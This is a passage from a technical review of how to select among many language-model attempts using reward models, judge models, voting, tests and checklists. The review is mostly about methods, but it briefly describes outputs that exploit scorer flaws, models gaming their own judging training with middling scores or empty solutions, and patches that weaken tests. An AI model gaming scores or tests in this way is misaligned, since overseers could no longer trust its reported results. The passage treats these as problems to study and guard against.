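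*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact accuracy for any number of attempts from the scorer's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct outputs that pass against the share of wrong ones that pass as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. The limit for many attempts depends on the curve's slope at the strict end, which replaces τ/f in the odds. The paper also proves that more attempts can lower accuracy on a right-or-wrong task only if the curve is not concave. The invented scorer's curve isn't concave because a score of 10 is less reliable than a 9.

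Results from a few attempts can't reveal that slope. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any scorer whose limit is below 100%, there are two others with almost the same results up to any chosen number of attempts, one with a limit of zero and one with a limit of 100%. In one of their experiments, on a single GSM8K question, several judge models gave nearly identical accuracy with up to three attempts and then diverged.

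*Whether or Where?* (2026) shows which outputs to examine instead. After N attempts, the value of one more depends mainly on how reliable the scores are near the top 1/N of the range. Someone planning 100 attempts therefore needs to know how often outputs in the top 1% of scores are correct. A pool of labelled outputs is enough to estimate accuracy for any number of attempts up to the size of the pool.

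### Selecting for the scorer's errors

Making more attempts raises the chance that at least one exploits a flaw in the scorer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-N returns only outputs the model produced, so an exploit matters only when it appears among the attempts. If one output in a thousand exploits a flaw and gets the highest possible score, ten attempts include such an output about 1% of the time, and a thousand attempts include one about 63% of the time.

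The mistakes need not be so distinct. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that wrong outputs can get the top score simply because their scores vary more. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct outputs, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong ones. The same share of each group scores above 3, but a wrong output is almost six times as likely as a correct one to score above 4.5.

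Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put a bound on the damage. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error over the model's own outputs. On a right-or-wrong task, once N is at least about 1/p, their result bounds the shortfall from perfect accuracy, up to a constant factor, by

e^(−pN) + √(Nε²)

The first term is close to the chance that no attempt is correct, and soon becomes negligible. With p = 0.30, it is about 0.2% after 20 attempts. The second term keeps growing. A scorer that is exact except on one output in a thousand, where it's off by a full point, has ε² = 0.001. The second term then reaches 1 at a thousand attempts, about when that output is likely to have appeared.

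The bound gives only the most that best-of-N could lose, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which it loses about that much. They also observed a decline on GSM8K, where choosing among 8,192 answers from the small model Phi-3-Mini with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model gave 5.6% lower accuracy than a single attempt. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy was 13.1% higher than with a single attempt.

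Stopping earlier is one remedy, but the best stopping point varies by task and is usually unknown. Huang and colleagues propose a method that limits how much a high score can increase an output's chance of selection. It picks an output at random, with weights proportional to how far each score exceeds a cut-off, so an output that the model rarely produces isn't certain to be selected whenever it appears. This changed the 5.6% loss to a 0.9% gain, which is within the margin of error of zero. With the larger reward model, the method gave a 12.4% gain, about the same as best-of-N.

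The method has a guaranteed minimum performance that doesn't decline with more attempts, but its best setting depends on the scorer's error, which is also usually unknown. It also can't make up for a bad scorer. Huang and colleagues prove that any method using the same samples and scores can, in the worst case, have a loss that grows with the scorer's error and with the rarity of good outputs. The possible loss is therefore largest on hard tasks here too, because good outputs are rare.

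### Asking for more verdicts

If one verdict from a judge model is unreliable, asking for several and taking the majority helps when the errors are random. The majority will still be wrong when a wrong output has some feature that makes most verdicts favourable.

According to Iyengar, going from one verdict to a majority of k lowers the precision ceiling exactly when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong outputs by more than that of correct ones. In one of his examples, the model is right 40% of the time. The judge always accepts 90% of correct outputs and never accepts the rest. For 60% of wrong outputs, the judge has a 75% chance of accepting on each verdict, and for the other 40%, it has a 5% chance. A single verdict accepts 47% of wrong outputs on average, and the majority of very many verdicts accepts 60%. Acceptance of correct outputs stays at 90%, so the ceiling falls from 56%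 to 50%.

But a higher false positive rate doesn't always lower the ceiling. If the judge instead accepts each correct output on 60% of verdicts, a majority vote over many verdicts accepts every correct output. The ceiling then rises from 46% to 53%, even though the vote accepts more wrong outputs than a single verdict would.

Iyengar tested the condition on verdicts from eight judge models. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using nine verdicts instead of one, each from a judge chosen at random, raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct answers by 2.6%. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but selection accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, using nine verdicts cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct answers by 7%. Selection accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four attempts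 and by 4.8 points with 64.

Using different judges doesn't make their errors independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had erred independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Giving more weight to better judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when the weighting used the correct answers.

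The two effective votes in the title come from the formula pollsters use for people in one household, with judges in place of household members. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) applied it to models comparing two responses in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They made ten judges by giving each of five small open models two styles of prompt. Together, the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

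These effective numbers measure how much evidence the votes contain but don't predict accuracy. A majority vote of the three frontier models was 93.3% accurate. A mixed panel of 11 frontier and open models was worth 3.8 independent judges, yet it was 91.5% accurate. On a second dataset, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with known answers to choose the voting rule.

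### Planning from a labelled pilot

More attempts, a second model and extra verdicts all draw on the same budget, and the best way to divide it depends on rates that differ between tasks, models and checks. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates these rates from a pilot. Someone collects attempts at a sample of tasks, typically 8 to 64 per task, labels each attempt right or wrong, and records the check's verdict or score for it.

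SPLIT uses this to estimate how success rates vary across tasks, how often the check accepts right and wrong outputs, how much different models' failures overlap across tasks, and how strongly repeated verdicts agree. It then uses the formula to predict selection accuracy for every plan that fits the budget and chooses the one with the highest predicted accuracy.

Ignoring the overlap between two models' failures can overestimate the gain from mixing them. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B mostly fail on the same problems. Adding the second model would gain about 5 points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6. SPLIT, which estimates the overlap, predicted 2.4. Judge accuracy also varies with question difficulty. On GPQA with 64 attempts, applying the judge's average rates to every question predicted a gain of 10.0 points from nine verdicts. Using separate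 rates for each question predicted 4.6, close to the actual 4.8.

Iyengar calibrated SPLIT on half of the tasks in each dataset and tested its plans on the other half. They came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because a small budget didn't cover even one of its attempts. Always asking for a single verdict was nearly optimal on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA.

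In results for coding agents, the best use of a check depends on the number of attempts. With a single attempt per bug on SWE-bench Verified, filtering patches through a judge model at a cut-off of 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and there was no other attempt to submit. SPLIT used no check for one attempt, a lenient cut-off for two and a stricter one for four or more. With more attempts, rejecting wrong patches helps more and mistakenly rejecting a correct one does less harm.

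SPLIT can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because an error that affects all plans equally doesn't change their ranking. On MATH, its largest forecasting error averaged 11.1 points, yet its choices were 0.54 points below the best. But this test used a simulated check. For coding agents, the result depended on the version of SPLIT. A version that assumed the same error rates for every bug lost 2.4 points, while one that let the rates vary lost 0.3. Choosing between the two versions automatically lost 0.6.

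The method also needs an answer key for the pilot tasks, but not afterwards. A company could use old bugs whose fixes it already trusts, or pay experts to label outputs, though experts make mistakes too. The pilot must also resemble the work to come. When Iyengar estimated coverage for a pool of 175 coding systems from only the 16 oldest, every forecasting method gave figures much too low.

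## Experiments in which models choose among their own attempts

Li and colleagues concluded that an agent must be able to evaluate its own attempts. They relied on General AgentBench, which combines 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks. The tasks cover four domains: web search, coding, reasoning over long documents, and tool use, which includes customer service. Such benchmarks usually give agents only the relevant tools, but here agents had 301 tools on every task and had to work out which ones were useful. All ten models had lower average scores with the full set of tools than with tools for a single domain, mostly by 10% to 30%.

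Five of the models then made four attempts at each task. Averaged over models and domains, coverage rose from 32% with one attempt to 46% with four. Li and colleagues tried three ways for an agent to choose one attempt: pairwise comparison, majority voting and what they call self-choice.

In pairwise comparison, the model reads the full records of two attempts, keeps the one it judges better and compares that with the next. Four attempts need three comparisons, and the final choice is graded. In majority voting, the model groups answers that mean the same thing and submits the answer of the largest group. Majority voting was possible for search and reasoning. For coding and customer service, Li and colleagues instead graded every attempt with the benchmark's tests and counted passes against failures, which a deployed agent couldn't do. The table omits those results.

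| Domain | One attempt | At least one of four | Pairwise choice among four | Majority vote among four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 19.1% | 29.7% | 24.2% | 25.1% |
| Coding | 16.8% | 30.0% | 25.2% | needs the answer key |
| Reasoning | 38.0% | 58.7% | 42.7% | 50.1% |
| Tool use | 52.3% | 66.4% | 52.2% | needs the answer key |

Pairwise comparison recovered 64% of the headroom in coding, 49% in search, 23% in reasoning and none in tool use. On the tool-use tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2's coverage rose from 60% to 81%, while its pairwise accuracy fell from 60% to 56%. Each domain has only 75 to 189 tasks, so small differences for a single model are weak evidence. But pairwise accuracy stayed below coverage for all five models in all four domains.

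In self-choice, the model judges each attempt separately as correct or wrong. The scores are higher, at 52% in reasoning and 58% in tool use, but Li and colleagues calculated them only over attempts that were correct. They therefore show how often a model recognises a right answer, not how accurate an agent's submissions would have been. A model that approved all five of the warehouse's patches would get a perfect score for recognising both good ones, yet it would have no way to choose among the five.

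Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 went on to make 8 and then 16 attempts at the coding and tool-use tasks. Coverage kept rising, and no method matched it. The majority vote's accuracy levelled off. This is expected of a vote that mostly counts passes and failures, because its accuracy tends towards the share of tasks the agent solves more than half the time. Pairwise comparison was less accurate than the vote but improved faster at the higher numbers of attempts.

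Li and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge the attempts, to test whether a stronger outside model would choose better. It generally did worse, scoring 31% with four attempts, averaged over models and domains, compared with 40% for self-choice. They hypothesize that this is due to "solution familiarity", meaning that work may be easier for a model to assess when it follows the model's own patterns of reasoning.

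GPT-5 may have been a stricter judge than the models were of their own work. With only one search attempt to judge, GPT-5 scored 6% when the agents were right 19% of the time, so it must have rejected about two thirds of the correct attempts. When the models judged their own single attempts, their scores always equalled their accuracy, as if they had approved all their correct work. The measure ignores wrong attempts, so it favours a lenient judge, and this comparison can't establish which judge would have submitted better answers.

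### Inconsistent judging and consistent mistakes

These are 2025 models, but newer agents also have a lot to gain from better selection. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) cite leaderboard results for Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks. If an oracle chose the best attempt, making five attempts instead of one would raise the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 13.0 points and that of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 20.9 points.

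Buvanesh and colleagues measured ranking error to find out why models capture only part of such gains when they judge their own work. Across all pairs of one right and one wrong solution to the same problem, they calculated how often the wrong solution scored at least as high as the right one. A judge model's scores vary each time it judges, so it misranks each pair with some probability p.

Let Z be 1 when the judge misranks a pair and 0 when it doesn't. The average of Z is then p. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the average of Z² is also p. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which for Z is p − p², or p(1 − p). It follows that

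p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term, the squared bias, measures how far the judge is from never misranking the pair. The second, the variance, measures how inconsistent the judge is, whichever of the two it favors.

Take a pair that the judge misranks 80% of the time. Its error of 0.80 is made up of 0.64 squared bias and 0.16 variance. A pair that the judge misranks 20% of the time has the same variance but a squared bias of only 0.04. If a majority of several independent judgements decides each ranking, the two pairs develop in opposite directions:

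| Judgements | Leaning wrong: error = squared bias + variance | Leaning right: error = squared bias + variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 = 0.64 + 0.16 | 0.20 = 0.04 + 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.90 = 0.80 + 0.09 | 0.10 = 0.01 + 0.09 |
| Very many | 1.00 = 1.00 + 0 | 0 = 0 + 0 |

The figures are rounded. More judging removes the variance from both pairs, but it settles on the wrong ranking for the first. Majority voting has the same limit, called the modal ceiling, when the most common answer is wrong. Here, the most common judgement is wrong.

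Buvanesh and colleagues tested this with two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Each model judged 128 of its own solutions to every problem in three sets: the HMMT mathematics tournament, the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and a collection of puzzles. Variance kept falling as the number of judging rounds grew. Squared bias fell at first, as verdicts settled on pairs the model tended to judge correctly, and then levelled off. Going from 10 rounds to 20 lowered the variance by 19% to 28% but changed the squared bias by at most 8%.

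After 20 rounds, squared bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, depending on the model and the problem set. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that this share would rise to between 91% and 99% if judging continued indefinitely. That estimate extends a fitted curve well past the measurements, but most of the error remaining after 20 rounds was already consistent.

### Comparing solutions side by side

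Changing how a model judges might remove bias that more judging of the same kind can't. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *V1* that models judge their own solutions better in pairs than one at a time. A model that scores solutions separately tends to give too many of them top marks. On one programming problem, only 4 of 16 solutions by Qwen3-4B-Instruct were correct, but the model gave 12 of the 16 a perfect score of 10, and the one it selected was too slow to pass. When it compared solutions in pairs, it selected a correct one that used a faster algorithm.

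Comparing every pair among 16 solutions would take 120 comparisons. The method in *V1* uses at most 48. It first compares each solution with a minimum number of others, then pairs solutions with similar results so far, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. In each comparison, the model rates both solutions from 1 to 10, and a wider margin counts for more. With GPT-OSS-20B, this method was more accurate than scoring each solution separately, by 7.3 points on the programming problems of CodeContests and 10.0 points on HMMT.

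Singh and colleagues also tested self-selection on real bug reports, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce eight patches for each of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite. Submitting the first patch fixed 26.3% of the bugs, choosing by separate scores fixed 28.3%, and choosing by pairwise comparison fixed 33.3%. The judge was given the bug report and the patches, but not the project's code, any test results or the records of the attempts. Self-selection can therefore improve results even for patches, where no literal vote is possible.

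SCORPIO, the method that Buvanesh and colleagues propose, shuffles the solutions, divides them into groups of four and has the model compare and score the solutions in each group in a single call. It then reshuffles and repeats, averages each solution's scores, and submits the solution with the highest average. One round on 128 solutions takes 32 calls, compared with 128 if the model scored them one at a time, so the same budget allows more judgements of each solution, which lowers the variance of its average score.

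Grouping can also lower the bias. One HMMT problem asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy certain equations, and the answer is 1/576. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 solutions, 45 gave that answer and 67 gave 576, so a majority vote would have been wrong. The solutions that gave 576 assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1, which the problem doesn't require. When the model judged one of these solutions in isolation, it gave it 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 trials. In random groups of four, the same solution got a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 trials. In one such group, seeing the other answer led the model to check whether the numbers could be below 1, and it found the faulty assumption.

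On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the best achieved by either separate scoring or the tournament from *V1*. It matched their best result at 17% to 41% lower cost. On code, all three methods reached about the same accuracy. Groups of eight increased the bias on code, so larger groups were not always better.

SCORPIO still left an average gap of 14.3 points between selection accuracy and coverage across the two models and three problem sets. A gap also appeared with a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1. SCORPIO compared summaries of these attempts, and selection accuracy levelled off about 9 points below coverage. Variance again fell while bias stayed the same.

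Singh and Buvanesh disagree about whether to choose opponents carefully. On 131 problems from LiveCodeBench, Singh and colleagues got 76.3% with matched opponents and 72.5% with random ones, a difference of five problems. Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairing reduces variance faster, probably because solutions with similar scores are hard to tell apart consistently. But the tournament had lower bias on LiveCodeBench, so neither rule is clearly better.

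### Training one model for both jobs

Models that have to judge solutions have usually been trained only to solve problems. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to do both. For each programming problem, the model wrote four solutions and judged pairs of them, and test suites determined the rewards for both tasks. As the model's solutions improved, it practised judging on better ones.

This kind of training can reward the wrong behaviour. A model that gives every solution a middling score is never badly wrong, but its scores don't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues rewarded only scores within 0.2 of the truth, on a scale from 0 for wrong to 1 for correct. A model can also make its own judging easy by writing empty solutions. To prevent that, they used only pairs that included at least one correct solution.

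With 16 solutions per problem, the resulting model reached 53.9% on an earlier set of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 47.4% for a model trained the same way to score each solution separately. Its single attempts also scored 2.7 to 8.7 points higher than those of a model trained only to write solutions. The finished model chooses without help, but its training depended on 24,000 problems with test suites, so it is less obviously useful for work without such tests.

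### Writing a new answer from the old ones

An agent can also read several attempts and write a new one that combines them. *V1* and *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* both examine recursive self-aggregation, which repeats this over many rounds. Each round produces a new pool of attempts from small random groups of the old ones.

Singh and colleagues found that the pool's coverage fell from round to round on LiveCodeBench, because correct solutions that were rare at the start tended to disappear. Buvanesh and colleagues found that a larger pool could make the final answers worse. With GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench, increasing the pool from 8 solutions to 128 lowered final accuracy by 6 points and used about 16 times as much computation.

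On one problem, part of the cause was that forbidden tool calls spread through the solutions. The task required a complete program and allowed no tool calls, but 5.8% of the first 128 solutions contained one, and by the last round 40% did. When SCORPIO scored the pool after each round and only the higher-scoring half went on to the next, such solutions almost vanished and accuracy on that problem rose from 40% to 87%, so attempts still need to be judged even when they are combined.

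### One right answer among two hundred

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) tested self-judging with a very large amount of compute. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, made 200 attempts at each problem and checked each attempt up to 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the solution as a formal proof with lemmas, then looked for errors. If the top solutions had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

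| Problem set | Problems | Solved in one attempt | Majority vote among 200 | Self-judging among 200 | At least one of 200 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second exam | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench mathematics | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 |

Self-judging beat voting on all four sets. It recovered 70% of the headroom on AIME (a competition for strong high-school students), 59% on MATH, 52% on LiveBench mathematics and 46% on LiveBench reasoning. Each result comes from a single run, and the AIME figure is based on only 15 problems.

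On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 attempts gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601, so a vote could not have selected it. But when the model checked the attempts, it approved the correct solution 98% of the time and solutions with the answer 1 at most 36% of the time. The model had repeatedly made the same mistake while solving the problem, but it could mostly detect the mistake when checking. Zhao and colleagues take results like this as evidence against the common belief that good selection needs a specially trained scorer.

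The comparisons at the end accounted for much of the improvement. Without them, self-judging solved 457 of the MATH problems, three fewer than the majority vote. The rewriting also helped. Without it, the share of wrong solutions that passed rose from 7% to 12% on a set of 120 AIME solutions from the previous year.

Zhao and colleagues found that selection accuracy rose with the number of attempts, even though each additional wrong attempt gives the judge another chance to err. They considered only problems that had at least one correct attempt and that the vote did not already get right. They call this effect implicit scaling. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also clearly written and complete, and therefore easier to approve. In the experiments by Buvanesh and colleagues, by contrast, the tournament's gap to coverage on LiveCodeBench grew from about 5 points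 with 8 solutions to 11 with 128. The two findings are compatible, because the gap can widen when coverage rises faster than selection improves.

At the time, the full procedure would have cost about $650 per question. Discarding weak solutions after ten checks reduced that to about $200, and using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker reduced it to $12. But with Flash checking Pro's solutions, the system solved 456 MATH problems, fewer than a plain vote did.

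Models of that period also did not judge carefully by default. Zhao and colleagues collected hard cases from their own experiments and gave them to other models with only a simple instruction to judge. GPT-4o accepted 69% of the wrong solutions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, accepted 31%. Taking the majority of five verdicts lowered o1-preview's rate to 21% but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 83%. Both results fit the split into bias and variance, because Sonnet mostly accepted wrong solutions and o1-preview mostly rejected them.

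### Voting on each step of a web task

All the methods so far choose among finished attempts. A web agent may not be able to make several attempts, because its clicks can place orders or change accounts. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies choosing among actions within a single run. At every step, the model proposes several next actions, such as clicking a button or typing into a field. A language model groups proposals that mean the same thing, such as "N/A" and "Not found", and the agent then carries out the action proposed most often.

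The experiments used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on two benchmarks. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, which a program grades by checking the final state of the site. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on real websites, and a judge model grades them.

| Proposals per step | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

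On WebArena-Lite, sampling ten proposals per step raised the score by 4.4 points but used nearly ten times as many tokens, and sampling twenty brought no further gain. On Online-Mind2Web, the agent did worse with every increase in the number of proposals. These results come from single runs with an imperfect grader, but the decline on Online-Mind2Web is steady.

Lee and colleagues think the likely cause is that votes still split among equivalent actions that are worded differently. The modal ceiling may also contribute, because voting favours the most common proposal even when it is wrong. Online-Mind2Web runs average more than 17 steps, which gives voting many chances to select a wrong action that a single proposal would sometimes have avoided.

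Having the same model read the proposals and pick one did better than counting votes. With five proposals, this arbiter raised success from 20.2% to 27.4% on Online-Mind2Web, but only from 42.4% to 42.8% on WebArena-Lite. The arbiter could fail by overruling strong agreement. In one run, nine of ten proposals agreed, but the arbiter chose the tenth and the task failed.

Lee and colleagues searched 495 runs on WebArena-Lite for steps where the most popular action led the next by more than 70% of the votes but the arbiter chose another action. Runs with no such step succeeded 46.9% of the time, compared with 36.6% for runs with one and 29.6% for runs with two or more. Difficulty may explain part of this pattern, since a run that is going badly tends to be longer and gives the arbiter more chances to intervene.

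The proposed remedy, CATTS, calls the arbiter only when the vote is close. One version uses the margin between the two most popular actions. With five proposals and the best-performing setting, the agent accepts an action that four or five proposals agree on and calls the arbiter otherwise. This version succeeded on 47.9% of WebArena-Lite tasks and used 12% fewer tokens than voting at every step. Another version, based on how widely the votes were spread, succeeded on 32.0% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, compared with 20.2% for voting and 22.6% for a single proposal.

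Those results come from the best of a range of settings, so they make the method look better than it typically is. The average over all settings on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%, 2.4 points above voting with ten proposals. Lee and colleagues also estimate that choosing the setting from a tenth of the tasks would lower the result by at most 1.1 points. The outcomes of those tasks must be known, so even this light form of self-selection works best when a few answers are available.

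### What self-selection can replace

The experiments support the need for an outside check only for mistakes that the model makes consistently, both when it solves a problem and when it judges the solutions, because none of the selection methods removes them. Voting can make up for errors that differ from one attempt to the next, and repeated judging can make up for an inconsistent judge. Comparing solutions can sometimes expose a mistake that most attempts share, as it did with the HMMT problem.

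A different judge might not make the same mistake. Buvanesh and colleagues tested this by having other models apply SCORPIO to Qwen3.5-4B's solutions. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ranking error on HMMT fell from 0.17 to 0.07, and the accuracy of the submitted answers rose from 67.6% to 75.0%. On LiveCodeBench, the error fell from 0.23 to 0.13 and accuracy rose from 57.0% to 71.6%. Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the same family as the solver, also judged the solutions better than the solver did.

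This result measures what the system would submit, and it is hard to reconcile with solution familiarity as a general rule, at least for mathematics and short programs. It does not show whether familiarity matters more for the long records of tool calls in General AgentBench.

A second judge can help even if it is no better overall than the first. Google's small model Gemma-4-E4B had about the same bias as Qwen3.5-4B on LiveCodeBench, but the two disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs. Only Qwen was right on 6.2% of all pairs, and only Gemma was right on 7.7%.

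## Experiments with tests, judge models and critics

A second model may avoid the solver's mistakes, but if it only reads the solutions, it can miss errors that running them would reveal. Selection systems for coding agents therefore usually include tests.

### Existing tests and tests that a model writes

A project's existing tests check behaviour that worked before the bug report. Engineers run them on a patch to catch regressions, meaning changes that break something else. Suppose the warehouse has a test that an order of 20 items gets two boxes. Attempts 3 and 4 fail this test because they add an empty box. The faulty program passes it, so attempt 1, which only rewords the packing slip, passes too. Catching attempt 1 requires a test that the faulty program fails, such as one based on the customer's order of 25 items.

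A project usually has no test for a new bug, so many systems have a model write one. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-stage procedure that the open coding agents DeepSWE and R2E-Gym use to choose among 16 attempts. A trained verifier scores every attempt and keeps the top half. The project's own tests filter these, and then tests that another agent wrote for the bug filter them again. The verifier's scores decide among the attempts that remain.

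For DeepSWE, making the 16 attempts takes about 850,000 tokens per bug, and choosing among them takes about 1,050,000, mostly because the verifier has to read the long records. Han and colleagues replaced the first reading with a filter that uses the agent's internal activations, saved during the attempts. This cut the compute used for choosing by 62%, and the share of bugs fixed went from 59.3% to 60.1%. The filter was trained on 2,766 earlier attempts with known outcomes, so training it still required an answer key for other projects.

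### When a test contains the same mistake as the patch

A model that misunderstands a bug can write the misunderstanding into its test. For example, if it believes that the right number of boxes is always one more than the old program gave, it might write a test that expects three boxes for 25 items and three for 20. Attempts 3 and 4 pass this test, while attempts 2 and 5 fail. A patch picked at random would be correct 40% of the time, but this test rejects every correct patch, so generating more attempts doesn't help.

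The mistake is in the expected output for 20 items. Grouping the patches by what they do avoids this problem because it needs no expected outputs. Software engineers call this differential testing. If two programs that should do the same job give different results for the same input, at least one of them is wrong.

*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to choose among programs. Its system runs a fuzzer on one of the programs. The fuzzer generates many inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. The system then runs all the programs on the saved inputs, divides the programs into two groups by their behaviour, and submits the most central member of the larger group. Choosing a program this way requires no model calls. On LiveCodeBench, the system used about 4% as many input tokens as an earlier method.

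The result depends on finding inputs that separate right programs from wrong ones. For the box bug, adding one and rounding up give the same answer unless the order is a multiple of ten. A random order has a one in ten chance of exposing the difference, and five have a 41% chance. A fuzzer might not do better, because if it starts from attempt 3, orders of 25 and 20 run the same line of code, so the second order reaches no new code. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* also reports that random inputs seldom expose the bugs that matter. Its agent studies how the programs differ and designs inputs to separate them, which improved results by up to 10% to 15% on competitive programming problems.

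Better inputs don't remove the modal ceiling, because most of the programs may share the same mistake.

### Checklists in place of tests

*TEX* (2026) cites earlier systems as evidence that running code gives a better signal than feedback in words alone. But in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) chose better patches with a written checklist than with model-written tests.

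In their method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the project and writes a checklist for the bug. The items cover whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether the patch does what the report requires, whether it avoids tricks such as weakening the tests, and whether it should run correctly. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads each patch and marks every item as met or not, and the score is the weighted share of items met. For the box bug, a useful item would check that an order exactly filling its boxes gets no extra box.

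Two small Qwen models each made 16 attempts at the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified:

| Way of choosing among 16 patches | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| The patch whose text is most like the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5's direct rating of each patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
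| Checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Oracle | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The checklist recovered 63% of the headroom for the first model and 56% for the second. Tests recovered 38% and 36%, barely more than choosing the patch that looked most like the others. A test can distinguish between patches only if it runs inside the project, and when the agent failed to produce a usable test file, every patch scored zero. The comparison also used the new tests without the regression tests that normally accompany them, so it may understate what a full set of tests can do.

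The models that wrote the checklists and scored the patches were much stronger than the ones that wrote the patches. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 67.4% of the same 500 bugs with a single attempt at each, though with different agent software. That is higher than an oracle could get from 16 attempts by either Qwen model, so asking Sonnet to write the patches would have worked better than using it to study each bug. Raghavendra and colleagues also trained smaller open models to write the checklists, which would make the method more practical.

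Hidden tests are also an imperfect standard. In a sample of 100 bugs, some patches passed the benchmark's tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist. GPT-5 classified 54% of the objections to these patches as substantive, such as a missed root cause or an unhandled edge case. The other 46% included demands for a particular fix. GPT-5 had also scored the patches, so its review was not independent.

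Checklists seem to work less well on patches from stronger models. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested the method on eight attempts per bug by two newer models. At least two attempts tied for the top score on 57.2% of the bugs with Nemotron 3 Ultra and on 88.8% with Qwen 3.6 27B. Some of these ties may have been harmless because all the tied patches were correct. But overall, the checklist raised accuracy only from 58.6% to 62.8% for Nemotron and from 64.5% to 65.6% for Qwen, recovering 24% and 8% of the headroom.

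One likely reason is that good models satisfy most requirements someone would list in advance. Yao and colleagues' method writes its criteria after reading the attempts, so the criteria can target differences between them, and adds more when scores tie. It also drops weak attempts before they finish. Accuracy reached 67.6% for Nemotron and 71.4% for Qwen, and the method used 9.1 million tokens per bug for Nemotron instead of about 25 million. It drew on lessons from other bugs with known outcomes to write the criteria.

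### Getting a finer score from a judge model

Judge models that give whole-number scores also produce many ties. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench V2, an ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 26.7% of comparisons. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) eliminated these ties without training a new model.

Before a language model writes a score, it computes a probability for every score it could give. An ordinary judge reports only the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and gives another a 51% chance of a 5 and a 49% chance of a 4. Both attempts get a 5, but weighting each score by its probability gives averages of 4.60 and 4.51, so the first attempt ranks higher. Kwok and colleagues use this average, on a 20-step scale.

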